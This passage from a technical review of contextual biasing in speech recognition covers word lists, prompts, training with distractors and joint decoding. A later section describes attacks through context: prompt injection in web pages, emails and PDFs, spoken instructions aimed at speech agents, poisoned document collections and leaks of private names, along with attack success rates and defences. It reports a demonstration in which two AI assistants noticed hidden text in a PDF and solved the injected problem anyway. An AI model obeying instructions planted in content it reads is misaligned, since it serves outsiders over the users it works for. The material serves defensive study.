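- 50 recordings (5%) contain a listed word. Without the list, the recogniser mishears it in half of them, or 25. The list corrects 60% of these, so 15 recordings improve.
- The other 950 contain no listed word. The list inserts a false one in 2% of them, so it spoils 19.

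The list corrects most of the errors it was meant for and still leaves four more recordings with errors than before. In general, it reduces the number of spoiled recordings only if

q · h · r > (1 − q) · f

where q is the share of recordings that contain a listed word, h is the share of those that the recogniser mishears, r is the share of these errors that the list corrects, and f is the rate of false insertions in the remaining recordings. With the rates above, q has to exceed 6.25%.

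The formula counts all errors equally, so it may make the ward's drug list look more useful than it is. A reader is more likely to check the recording when a drug name is garbled than when it is wrong but correctly spelled and on the list.

Many tests can't reveal this problem because every recording in them contains a listed word. Huber and Waibel built their main comparison that way, although they also ran the test with irrelevant lists that made one method insert many false words. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic mixture in *SALMONN-2*, where only 37% of clips contained a listed word and random distractors filled each list up to 20, 50 or 100 entries. The table gives the overall WER in per cent, followed by the B-WER.

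| Model | No list | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 9.3 / 15.8 | 18.0 / 19.0 | 17.9 / 19.7 | 19.8 / 21.0 |
| MOSS-Audio | 8.6 / 15.2 | 8.7 / 9.1 | 8.9 / 9.6 | 9.3 / 10.2 |
| SALMONN-2 | 9.0 / 15.4 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 8.5 / 7.9 | 8.7 / 8.8 |

MOSS-Audio's results show the break-even problem in real data. Giving the model a list of 100 words cut its errors on those words by a third but raised its overall error rate from 8.6% to 9.3%. Listed words appeared only about once in every two clips on average, so a small increase in errors on the other words outweighed the gain. Audio Flamingo 3 got worse even on the listed words. SALMONN-2 improved both on listed words and overall after training with lists, many of which contained none of the words in the recording.

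### Names from the clip and names from the whole call

List quality matters in the same way on real business recordings. Durmus and colleagues designed Contextual Earnings-22, the test of names in company earnings calls, to compare a perfect list with one a user might have.

They had GPT-5 extract the names from transcripts of calls that lasted about an hour, then cut a 15-second clip around each chosen name and checked every clip by hand. They corrected words in 29.5% of the clips. One transcript, for example, had "BRI Benelexa" instead of "BRI Danareksa". The test set has 630 clips from 46 calls, with 1,259 spoken names. Another 130 clips from other calls are for tuning.

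Each 15-second clip comes with a local list of the names spoken in it and a global list of the names from the whole call. Many names on the global list are plausible but not spoken in the clip. A name in the output counts as correct only if it is spelled correctly and appears in the right place.

Durmus and colleagues tested six systems: three commercial services, the free version of Whisper, and two that use the CTC word spotter. For most of them, the local list gave a better combination of precision and recall than the global one. The global list mainly lowered precision. Several systems still found about as many of the spoken names, but also wrote more names that nobody had said. Recall changed more in others, which may reflect how each service formats or uses its list.

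The test comes from Argmax, which sells one of the six systems. The team tuned both word-spotting systems on the 130 spare clips. Argmax's *Customize Speech-to-Text* (2025) reports that a list raised the F-score of the company's system from 64% to 92% on an earlier version of the test, level with the best cloud service. The F-score doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are false names.

Even a perfect list can lead a model to write false names, because each entry is a distractor everywhere except where the speaker says it. In one clip, a moderator introduced Julien Quenouille from Exane, who then greeted Dan and Johan. Without a list, the Argmax system wrote "Don" for Dan and "Yoran" for Johan. With a list, it got Dan right, but it replaced Johan with "Julien" and inserted "Dan" into Quenouille's name. Both names are spoken elsewhere in the clip, so they would be on the local list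 too.

"Yoran" at least looks like an attempt at an unfamiliar name. "Julien" looks correct, so a reader would have less reason to doubt it.

### Repeated names, missing text and a transcript in Swedish

The word spotter can only replace words at places where it finds a match, so its mistakes stay local. A list in a prompt can disrupt the whole transcript. Durmus and colleagues give three examples from versions of Whisper:

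- For a clip about a company called Sify, the free version skipped the opening sentences and then wrote "Sify" over and over.
- OpenAI's service stopped after a few words of thanks and left out the introduction of the next speaker, which contained all the listed names.
- On another clip, the same service wrote the transcript in Swedish, although the speaker was using English.

The Swedish transcript contained all three names from the clip, spelled correctly. It could have scored well on a test that counted only names, which is why Durmus and colleagues also report word error rate. They describe the language switching as occasional.

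Whisper treats its prompt as earlier speech, so it may continue the list of names with another name. That may explain the repetition, though nobody has tested this on these clips.

Speech LLMs can also fail when the list is long. Gong and colleagues attribute their prompted model's failure on long lists to hallucination. Missing text was the main problem in a Mandarin test by Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Decoding Method for Controllable Contextual Speech Recognition Based on Speech LLM*. They trained a speech LLM on short lists containing only names from the recording. With a list of 400 names, it got 6.4% of characters wrong, compared with 3.4% without a list. The paper attributes the harm from long lists to substitutions and insertions, but in its own figures for this list, omitted characters account for about four fifths of the increase in errors.

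These failures all happen because a speech LLM uses its whole prompt to compute the probability of every token, so a confusing prompt can affect any part of the output. Shallow fusion changes only the scores of listed words, and it does so with a bonus that the operator can reduce, which a speech LLM doesn't have.

The effect varies widely between models. In Joshi and colleagues' test of Indian languages, lists from the wrong field barely affected two of the four models. Context is particularly risky when it comes in a form the model wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a synthetic recording of each word's pronunciation to the list. This helped SALMONN-2, but MOSS-Audio had not been trained on such recordings, and its WER rose to 26.5% with 20 entries and 65.5% with 100.

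### Training with names that sound alike

One remedy is to train on lists whose entries are as easy to confuse as those in real lists. CLAS, the Google recogniser that reads a list through an attention layer, was trained on random phrases, which are easy to tell apart. In use, it had to distinguish between contacts such as Joan and John. *Contextual Speech Recognition with Difficult Negative Training Examples* (Alon, Pundak and Sainath, 2018) changed the training lists in two ways.

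First, they took proper nouns from the training transcripts instead of random phrases. Second, they added similar-sounding alternatives for each one, which they found by running another recogniser on a large collection of speech and comparing its competing transcripts. If two transcripts of the same recording differed only in "John Lennon" and "John Lemon", the pair became a candidate, and pairs that occurred more often scored higher. For each name, the software kept the three highest-scoring alternatives that passed a test of phonetic similarity.

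The model then had to use the audio to pick the right entry, since several entries had similar spellings. The table gives word error rates in per cent on synthetic requests.

| Requests for | Random phrases | Proper nouns | Random phrases with sound-alikes | Proper nouns with sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 9.8 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Contacts | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 5.3 |
| Chatbots | 15.2 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

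Combining the two changes roughly halved the errors on songs and contacts. Sound-alikes mattered most for the chatbots, whose lists had more than 3,000 entries. In one example, the model trained without sound-alikes wrote "sleepy carrots" for "creepy carrots", and the model trained with them got it right.

Without a list, the model's error rate rose from 6.4% to 8.8% on voice searches and from 5.6% to 6.2% on dictation. The model had probably come to depend on the list, because it always had one in training. Alon and colleagues then removed the list from 30% of the training examples. This lowered the error rates without a list to 6.8% on voice searches and 5.5% on dictation, while those on songs and contacts rose only to 6.6% and 5.7%. An operator who trains a recogniser can adjust the share of training examples without a list according to how often users will have one.

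These experiments tested the model either with a list that contained the right phrase or with no list. They don't show how often the model would insert a false name from a list that didn't apply.

### Switching the list on only when it is likely to apply

The simplest way to avoid false insertions is to use the list less often. Hu and colleagues describe a method from earlier work at Google that activates the listed phrases only after certain opening words. A list of contacts might become active after "call" or "text", and a list of places after "directions to".

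This raises q in the break-even formula. Contact names may occur in only 5% of what people say to an assistant, but in most requests that begin with "call". Recordings that don't begin with "call" get no bonus, so the list adds no false names to them.

However, this method does not help with names in any other position. "Is Kaity free tonight?" contains a contact but no opening word that would activate the list. The method also depends on the recogniser getting the opening words right. It suits commands much better than conversation, where a name can come anywhere.

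Hu and colleagues don't measure the effect, but results for a similar restriction in CLAS suggest that it can be large. With standard training, holding back each phrase until its opening words had appeared lowered the error rate on Alon and colleagues' chatbot requests from 15.2% to 8.9%. When the model was trained with proper nouns and sound-alikes, the restriction lowered the rate from 11.3% to 8.0%. The restriction still helps with long lists even when the model is good at telling similar names apart.

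A network can also learn when to use the list. In *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier estimates at each step the probability Q that the current sound belongs to anything on the list. The output is then

P(token) = (1 − Q) · P_recogniser(token) + Q · P_list(token)

When Q is close to zero, the list has almost no influence, however long it is. This is a more direct version of the "no bias" entry in CLAS, because the classifier has its own training target. Most training steps have nothing to do with the list, so training gives extra weight to the steps the classifier gets wrong.

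The complete method also discards irrelevant phrases in several rounds before it computes P_list. Compared with earlier methods, it raised the average F-score on listed phrases by up to 21% (relative) on one Mandarin collection and up to 28% on another. These gains are for the whole method, so the classifier's share is unclear.

### Training with lists that don't apply

Training doesn't teach a model to ignore a list if the list always contains the right word. Yang and colleagues therefore gave SALMONN-2 many lists without the right word. Only about 30% of its training recordings for this task contained a rare word that belonged on the list, and the software left that word off 10% of the time. The lists for the other recordings contained only distractors, usually 25 to 50 of them.

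After this training, lists of up to 100 words, twice the length of most training lists, lowered SALMONN-2's error rate on listed words (B-WER) without raising it on other words. The benefit shrank as the lists grew, with B-WER rising from 7.5% with 20 words to 8.8% with 100.

A version without the contextual training did much worse. In one format, a list of 100 entries didn't help, and in the other, its WER reached 57.3%. That version was never trained with lists at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much the distractor-only lists contributed.

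Fang and colleagues' test isolates the effect of distractors better. They trained a second model on lists that mixed the right names with 5 to 50 names from other sentences. The table shows the share of characters each model got wrong.

| List in use | Trained on exact lists | Trained with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38% | 3.28% |
| Exact | 2.56% | 2.49% |
| 233 rare names | 4.18% | 3.10% |
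| 400 names | 6.35% | 2.93% |

Training with distractors made the long lists helpful instead of harmful, and the model did slightly better even with an exact list or no list. The improvement also held for lists eight times as long as any in training.

Gu, Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with more distractors improved results on long lists but worsened them on short ones. They add that using many distractors can increase confusion between the right phrase and similar ones. Those problems arose in recognisers that process the list through an attention layer, and 50 distractors may be too few to cause them in a speech LLM. Operators should train with lists about as long as the ones in use, and test the shortest as well as the longest.

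### Rewarding the model for leaving words out

Ordinary training teaches a model to reproduce the correct transcript one token at a time, and doesn't treat false names differently from other mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores complete transcripts, so it can treat them as a separate kind of mistake.

Kong and colleagues, whose system retrieves a few medical terms or film titles for each recording, used two rewards. The first gives the model 1 for each entry in the prompt that appears in both its output and the correct transcript, or in neither, and 0 otherwise. So the model gets the same reward for leaving out an unspoken entry as for writing a spoken one. The second is 1 minus the word error rate, which discourages the model from making errors elsewhere in the sentence to get the entries right.

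During training, the model produces six transcripts for each recording and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The next table shows the results with two retrieved entries per recording. The first two rows give the share of important terms missing from the transcript, and the last gives the share of completely correct sentences among about 5,000 ordinary recordings.

| Measure | No list | List | List, after rewards |
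|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television terms missing | 22.6% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Medical terms missing | 23.3% | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| Ordinary sentences correct | 77.5% | 77.4% | 78.2% |

The ordinary recordings test how the model handles lists that rarely apply. Before training with the rewards, retrieved entries made almost no difference there: the model got about six fewer sentences right in 5,000. After training, it did slightly better with a list than it had without one. Some of that gain probably came from the second reward, which improves transcription in general.

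The experiment didn't test the rewards separately, and it counted the terms the model missed but not those it falsely inserted. The better scores fit the idea that the model learned to ignore wrong entries, but a count of false insertions would have shown this directly.

The balance of the reward also matters. Ren and colleagues used a reward that gave extra weight to listed words, and it worked very well on lists that always included the right words. Those results don't show how such a model behaves when the list contains only distractors.

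### Decoding with and without the list

All the training methods require access to the model's weights. Joint decoding works on a finished speech LLM, provided that the operator can read its token probabilities. Fang and colleagues run the model twice on the same recording, once with the list in the prompt and once without, and mix the probabilities at each step:

P(token) = w · P(token | audio, list) + (1 − w) · P(token | audio)

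Both runs then continue from the same chosen token, so their output text stays the same. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and setting w = 0 removes the list's effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this filters out false names. Suppose the speaker says an ordinary word. With the list, the model gives a listed name a probability of 0.6 and the right word 0.3. Without the list, it gives the name 0.01 and the right word 0.95. With w = 0.7, the combined scores are 0.42 for the name and 0.50 for the right word, so the model outputs the right word. It outputs a false name only if the list makes that name very probable or the name is somewhat probable from the audio alone.

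A name that the speaker did say can still get the highest probability. If the name has probability 0.9 with the list and 0.05 without it, and the usual misspelling has 0.08 with the list and 0.8 without it, the mixture gives the name 0.65 and the misspelling 0.30.

The table shows results for the model trained with distractors, using the list of 400 names. Precision and recall are for the rare names.

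| Weight w | Precision | Recall | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 23% | 3.28% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 43% | 3.20% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 64% | 2.88% |
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 2.93% |

At 0.7, the model wrote far fewer false names than with ordinary prompting but missed more real ones. The overall error rate hardly changed, so the choice depends on which mistake matters more to the user. Someone searching an archive may prefer ordinary prompting for its higher recall, and a hospital may prefer 0.7 for its higher precision.

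Joint decoding made a much bigger difference for the model trained only on exact lists. With ordinary prompting and 400 names, just 17% of the rare names this model wrote were correct. A weight of 0.7 raised this to 98% and cut the character error rate from 6.35% to 3.26%. Recall fell from 52% to 33%, still above the 23% without a list. Joint decoding removed nearly all the harm, but it didn't give this model the benefit the other gained from better training.

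Running the model with two prompts takes more computation because it calculates the probabilities for every token twice. Fang and colleagues call this the method's main drawback but don't report how much slower it is. Kong and colleagues also combine the two kinds of decoding in their system but don't measure the effect of the combination separately.

A negative weight reverses the method, making the listed words less likely to be output. Fang and colleagues suggest this for sensitive words. With a weight of −0.1, recall of the rare names fell from 23% to 17%, and the character error rate rose only from 3.28% to 3.36%. A weight of −1 removed nearly all the names but raised the error rate to 4.75%.

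## Can an outsider steer the model through its context?

An outsider who can write to a model's context can steer the model, and how far depends on the type of context. A bonus for listed words affects only which words appear in the transcript, but that is enough to replace one name with another. Free text in a prompt can change the task. Current defences stop most known attacks, but attackers who adapt still get past them in some tests.

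Unlike over-biasing, which a poor list can cause by accident, manipulation requires someone with a motive and a way to write to the context. The risk of manipulation therefore depends first on who has that access.

### Who can write to the context

| Context | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Contact names | The user, and people whose contact details the user saves |
| Shared vocabulary | Any colleague with permission to edit it |
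| Video titles and descriptions | Whoever uploads the video |
| Web pages and emails | Almost anyone |
| Document collection | Anyone who can add or edit a document |
| Aircraft positions | Anyone with a suitable radio transmitter |
| The audio itself | Anyone within range of the microphone |

Attackers already use the most open of these. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

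*Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) points out that aircraft position broadcasts carry no authentication. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) considers attackers, on the ground or in the air, who alter genuine messages or transmit fake ones. False aircraft can then appear on a controller's display.

These works don't cover speech recognition, but we can easily infer the consequences for a callsign list. A false aircraft adds a wrong callsign to the list, and a falsified identity can remove the one the controller is about to say. The two-step method of Nigmatulina and colleagues would be especially vulnerable because it always chooses the closest callsign on the list.

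### What a hostile word list can do

Cochran and colleagues, in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, distinguish lists that act on the decoder, the part of a recogniser that writes the transcript, from text sent through the same channel as instructions. This difference limits the damage a list can do. In shallow fusion, the software only adds a number to the scores of listed words. If someone puts an instruction on the list, the recogniser becomes more likely to write those words when the audio resembles them, but it cannot carry out the instruction.

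In *Fast and Robust Unsupervised Contextual Biasing for Speech Recognition*, Kang and Zhou (2020) tested this limit with a deliberately harmful list. Their method groups words that occur in similar sentences and gives a listed word a larger bonus the rarer it is within its group. "Barter" gets a bonus of 4.24, while the more common "trade" gets 0.02. The training text determines these values, so whoever writes the list can't raise them.

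The hostile list contained 10,000 words drawn at random from the 100,000 most common. Kang and Zhou used 7,064 recordings that the recogniser had got partly wrong without a list. Its word error rate on them was 16.65%.

| Number of word groups | WER with the missing words listed | WER with the hostile list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.55% | 18.68% |
| 500 | 10.77% | 17.38% |
| 5,000 | 12.40% | 16.81% |

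Even the worst result added only two percentage points. More groups mean smaller bonuses, which reduce the harm from a hostile list but also the benefit of a good one. Irrelevant lists can also do little harm. In *WeNet 2.0* (2022), which describes a speech recognition toolkit, raising the bonus from 0 to 10 increased the error rate from 7.45% to 8.06% on 107 Mandarin recordings that contained none of the listed names.

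However, both tests measure general damage, and an attacker may want to change only one name. Kang and Zhou suggest removing common words from lists, which would stop their attack but not an attack that uses one rare name. Their method would give that name a particularly large bonus.

In the earlier example of Kaity, one new contact is enough to misdirect a call. Suppose the user saves a contact called Katie, so that both names get the bonus of 1.5. The score for "call Katie" rises from −1.1 to 0.4 and the score for "call Kaity" rises from −2.3 to −0.8, so the phone calls Katie when the user wants Kaity. Anyone who could add that contact could redirect the calls, even with the recogniser working as designed.

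The limit also depends on how the list reaches the model. A list in a speech LLM's prompt is free text that the model processes together with its instructions. Even harmless names in a prompt led OpenAI's service to write one English clip in Swedish. An operator with access to the model's token scores can avoid this by using LOGIC instead of a list in the prompt.

### Instructions hidden in text

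In prompt injection, an outsider places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attack works because language models don't inherently separate trusted instructions from other text in the same input, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, were asked to write full solutions to an algebra quiz with five required questions. The PDF also contained a problem invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. Their mathematics was correct, so checking the answers would not have revealed that an outsider had added to the assignment.

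The consequences are worse when an agent can act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an assistant to forward the user's messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to this kind of attack.

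On a fixed set of 1,804 known attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 was 1.0%. Attackers who could adapt did much better. The table below shows Anthropic's other tests, which gave the attacker 200 attempts per scenario, or 10 in the browser. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting | Without added protection | With added protection |
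|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.3%; 31 of 40 | 2.1%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9%; 38 of 40 | 12.8%; 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.6%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The added protection consists of probes that inspect files, web pages and other material before the model acts on them. In the browser, a second program also blocks dangerous actions.

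The coding results are close to a worst case, because Gray Swan, the company that built the attacker, had trained it on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers seldom know their target that well, and repeated attempts may lead to their detection.

The stronger coding attacker also succeeded only when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, and users get the whole system, including the older model.

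A defence's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another. The Decoder reported that no browser attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. But in Anthropic's September tests, the stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios and 91% of attempts without the probes. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, also found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

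### Instructions spoken aloud

A speech LLM that acts as an agent can receive an instruction through the microphone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such agents on recordings in which a third party's instruction overlapped with the user's speech. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the attacks succeeded 69.10% of the time on average. Listeners in tests found some of the instructions hard to notice or understand.

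The agents ran in an isolated test environment, so the figure measures how often the model chose the attacker's action. A finished product might still block that action or ask the user first. Liu and colleagues confirmed that selected attacks worked on a commercial smartphone and informed the companies concerned.

Their defence separates the overlapping voices and checks whether each instruction fits the main speaker's voice, without needing a stored sample of that voice. It detected up to 96% of attacks, but false alarms increased when several people were talking. This is a serious drawback for meetings and hospital consultations, where several people may have good reason to speak.

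An ordinary recogniser would only transcribe a spoken instruction, but an agent that reads the transcript might follow it, and the transcript may not show who said what. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of these risks, therefore recommends keeping information about the speaker attached to the words as they are turned into text and then into requests for action. Current defences handle separate parts of this problem, such as recognising a fake voice or ignoring bystanders.

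### False documents in a collection

Attackers can also poison a document collection by planting text that leads the model to a wrong or harmful answer. The text need not contain an instruction. A false dose in a hospital guideline would be enough if the search returned it and the model relied on it.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) tested systems that retrieve example code before writing their own. Of 85 planted examples, 84 reached the top three search results. The model wrote code with a security flaw in 60 of the 85 cases, or 71%, even though a defence had added security advice to the prompt. The advice seemed to help with some kinds of flaw, such as unsafe database queries, but the defence left the planted code in the prompt alongside it.

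### Private names that appear in a transcript

Context can also reveal information to people who shouldn't have it. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says "Texas" while the prompt contains "Nexus", the name of a confidential project. If the model writes "Nexus", everyone who reads the transcript learns the name. This can happen by accident, but a curious participant could also say similar words on purpose to find out which names the prompt contains.

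Züfle and Niehues took names from recorded speeches and talks and paired each with a word that differed by one or two speech sounds. They put the similar word in the prompt and counted how often the model wrote it instead of the name that was spoken. They tested 679 pairs on two speech LLMs, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, which they had first trained to use prompts.

These models never wrote the similar word when it was absent from the prompt. Adding it to the prompt caused leaks, and placing it in a full sentence caused more. Ten sentences of context were about as risky as one. Leakage rose substantially when the models had also been trained on recordings of the similar word, especially if the sentence in the prompt closely matched what the speaker said.

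Adding the spoken word to the prompt alongside the private one strongly reduced the leaks and only slightly worsened recognition of the spoken word. An operator can do this for known pairs, such as two similar surnames, but can't predict every ordinary word that might resemble a private one. Training on the private words instead of putting them in the prompt gave the best balance, with high accuracy and almost no leakage. Züfle and Niehues consider this unrealistic for many users, because training is expensive and the same prompt often serves other tasks, such as writing a summary.

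A bounded bonus can still cause this kind of leak by replacing a spoken word with a listed one, but it limits the leak to entries that sound like something in the recording. A language model that follows an injected instruction might reveal the whole list. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret in their prompts.

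The simplest precaution is to build a separate list for each group of readers. For example, a hospital could list only the current patient's name, so that another patient's similar-sounding name can't end up in the notes.

### Marking data and ranking instructions

One defence puts special markers around untrusted text to show the model that the text is data rather than instructions. StruQ does this and trains the model to respect the markers. According to *A Layered Security Framework*, a model without that training may ignore them. Repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message is easier, but it helps only modestly and doesn't address instructions hidden in retrieved text.

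Developers can also train a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that training against an automated attacker raised resistance to instructions in outside content from 96.23% to 99.79%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker still had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

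Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The internal test came from the same programme as the training attacks, so the outside attacks were probably less familiar to the model.

Some models are also worse than others at ranking instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a claim of authority or expertise can override the ranking.

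Neither defence addresses false facts. A planted guideline with the wrong dose is already in the right place, is marked as data, and contains no instructions to the model, so the model is supposed to use it.

### Checking the context before the model uses it

An operator can keep false documents out by accepting only those on an approved list, or manifest. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this on building regulations, with 360 planted documents. The measure of how much planted material the search retrieved was 0.969 without a defence and zero with the manifest. The search still found about 55 planted passages per question, but the software removed them all before they reached the model.

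The manifest can be used to check where a document came from, but not whether it is true. If an attacker can alter an approved document or the manifest itself, the check may fail. An operator could apply the same approach to word lists by accepting new entries only from a staff directory or a drug register.

The full system had another layer, which withheld an answer if it couldn't confirm every sentence against the cited text. This layer withheld answers to 76% of all questions, including 73% of those in the clean data. In one test, turning on every layer cut successful attacks from 15.7% to zero but raised the share of disrupted answers from 52.8% to 88.4%. Users got no answer instead of a wrong one, so they still didn't get the correct answer.

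Other defences try to recognise planted text without a manifest. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two that act during the search. In a test on one search model, attack success reached 90% without them and stayed at 6% or below with them. *GuardRAG* (2026) filters the passages after the search. With the filter, attack success averaged 0.8% to 8.0% across three collections of questions, and the measured loss of good evidence was at most 10%. These defences suit collections that change too fast for anyone to approve each document, but they can miss attacks unlike those tested.

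The natural way to check aircraft broadcasts is to compare them with radar. *Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) describes software that does this to find false aircraft. Radar is less useful against a real aircraft that broadcasts another aircraft's identity, because there is an aircraft at the reported position. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns that even secondary radar, which questions aircraft by radio, would not expose this deception.

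### Limiting what the model can do

If a model might follow a hostile instruction, the operator can limit the harm by restricting its actions after it reads untrusted text. For instance, the operator could stop an agent that summarises emails from sending any until the user approves. A speech recogniser that only writes transcripts has this kind of restriction by design.

Anthropic's browser results offer some support. Probes on incoming text and a program that blocks dangerous actions together reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 10 to zero. But the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to these defences.

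Asking the user to confirm important actions also prevents mistakes. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, instructions about when to ask lowered the share of tasks with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Those tasks tested ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, so the effect on prompt injection could differ. Users may also approve a harmful action if the request looks routine.

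Ordinary software can check the output without relying on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* compared nine defences in more than 20,000 attacks by an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Deciding what such a filter should block is easy for a password, which should never appear in a response. It is much harder for a bias list, because the operator supplied the names so that the recogniser would write them when someone says them.

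### Comparing answers with and without the context

The operator can also run the model with and without the context to see what the context changed. Joint decoding, which mixes the probabilities from both runs, should make a hostile list entry less effective, although Fang and colleagues tested only ordinary lists.

*RAGuard* (2026) uses a related idea for retrieved text. When it flags a question as suspicious, it removes one passage that strongly influences the answer. When planted text made up 10% of the collection, this reduced attack success from 7.2% to zero. The share of useful passages in the top five results barely changed, from 0.318 to 0.314, but it fell to 0.274 when planted text made up 30%. Some conditions had as few as 33 questions open to attack, so a small risk could remain even where the measured success rate was zero.

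If the model answers very differently with and without the context, the context affected the answer, but it isn't necessarily malicious. Documentation for a changed software function should alter the model's code, and a planted document could alter it just as much, so someone still has to check whether the source is trustworthy.

The same kind of comparison can expose problems with defences. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran matching questions with clean and poisoned collections, with and without each defence. Some defences stopped certain attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in cases where the unprotected system had not given it. The ranking of the defences also changed with the scoring method, partly because an answer can mention a false claim to reject it. A count of successful attacks would miss both problems, so operators should also compare individual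 answers before and after adding a defence.

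## When is context a better remedy than retraining or replacing the model?

Context is the better remedy when the errors are in words that someone can list in advance, especially if those words change too often for retraining to keep up. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples from the new setting, works better when the errors come from the sound of the speech. Air traffic control has both problems. In a direct comparison there, fine-tuning lowered the error rate about twice as much as the best prompt, but supplying the right callsign improved callsign recognition more than fine-tuning did.

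### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same recordings

Piaget made that comparison by testing two copies of Whisper-medium on an hour of real radio traffic from ATCO2, a European collection. One copy had no special training, and the other had trained on 190 hours of transcribed air traffic speech. Each cell gives the WER, then the share of callsigns that were completely right, both in per cent.

| Model | No prompt | 15 example transcripts | The exact callsign |
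|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 44.6 / 19.6 | 30.4 / 24.4 | 31.5 / 44.0 |
| Whisper-medium, fine-tuned | 17.8 / 39.2 | 15.9 / 42.5 | 14.7 / 46.0 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 43.8 / 20.9 | 30.5 / 28.9 | 32.1 / 31.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered the word error rate by 26.8 points, and the example transcripts, which came from the test recordings, lowered it by 14.2. Switching to the larger model lowered it by only 0.8.

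For callsigns, however, the ordinary medium model got 44.0% right when given the exact callsign, more than the fine-tuned model did without a prompt. No user could supply that prompt, but the result shows how much one current fact can improve accuracy on the words it covers.

Training on the right recordings can still matter more than context, even for callsigns. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) compares two recognisers of the same design on recordings from NATS, the British air traffic service. The first, trained on data that included NATS recordings, got 86.7% of callsigns right. The second, trained on 500 hours of recordings from elsewhere, got 39.9% right. Boosting only the correct callsign raised these figures to 96.1% and 70.0%, so the second recogniser with perfect context still did worse than the first without it. The comparison isn't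 quite fair to the second recogniser, because software had produced its training transcripts.

A callsign list also leaves most other errors uncorrected. With a realistic list, errors on callsign words fell by 51% for the first recogniser and 34% for the second, but errors across whole transmissions fell by only 10% and 12%. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports reductions of 15.0% and 3.4% on the same hour of ATCO2 that Piaget used.

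Accents are one problem that a list can't fix. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper for Southeast Asian accents. According to Chung, about 11 hours of recordings lowered the word error rate on such speech to 9.8%, below that of models trained on Western accents.

### Training with little transcribed speech

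Fine-tuning usually requires recordings with correct transcripts, which are scarce in this field. A survey by Li and colleagues lists two public datasets, with 11 and 20 hours of speech, and several larger private ones. ATCO2 has more than 5,000 hours, but only one hour is free, and software produced most of its transcripts.

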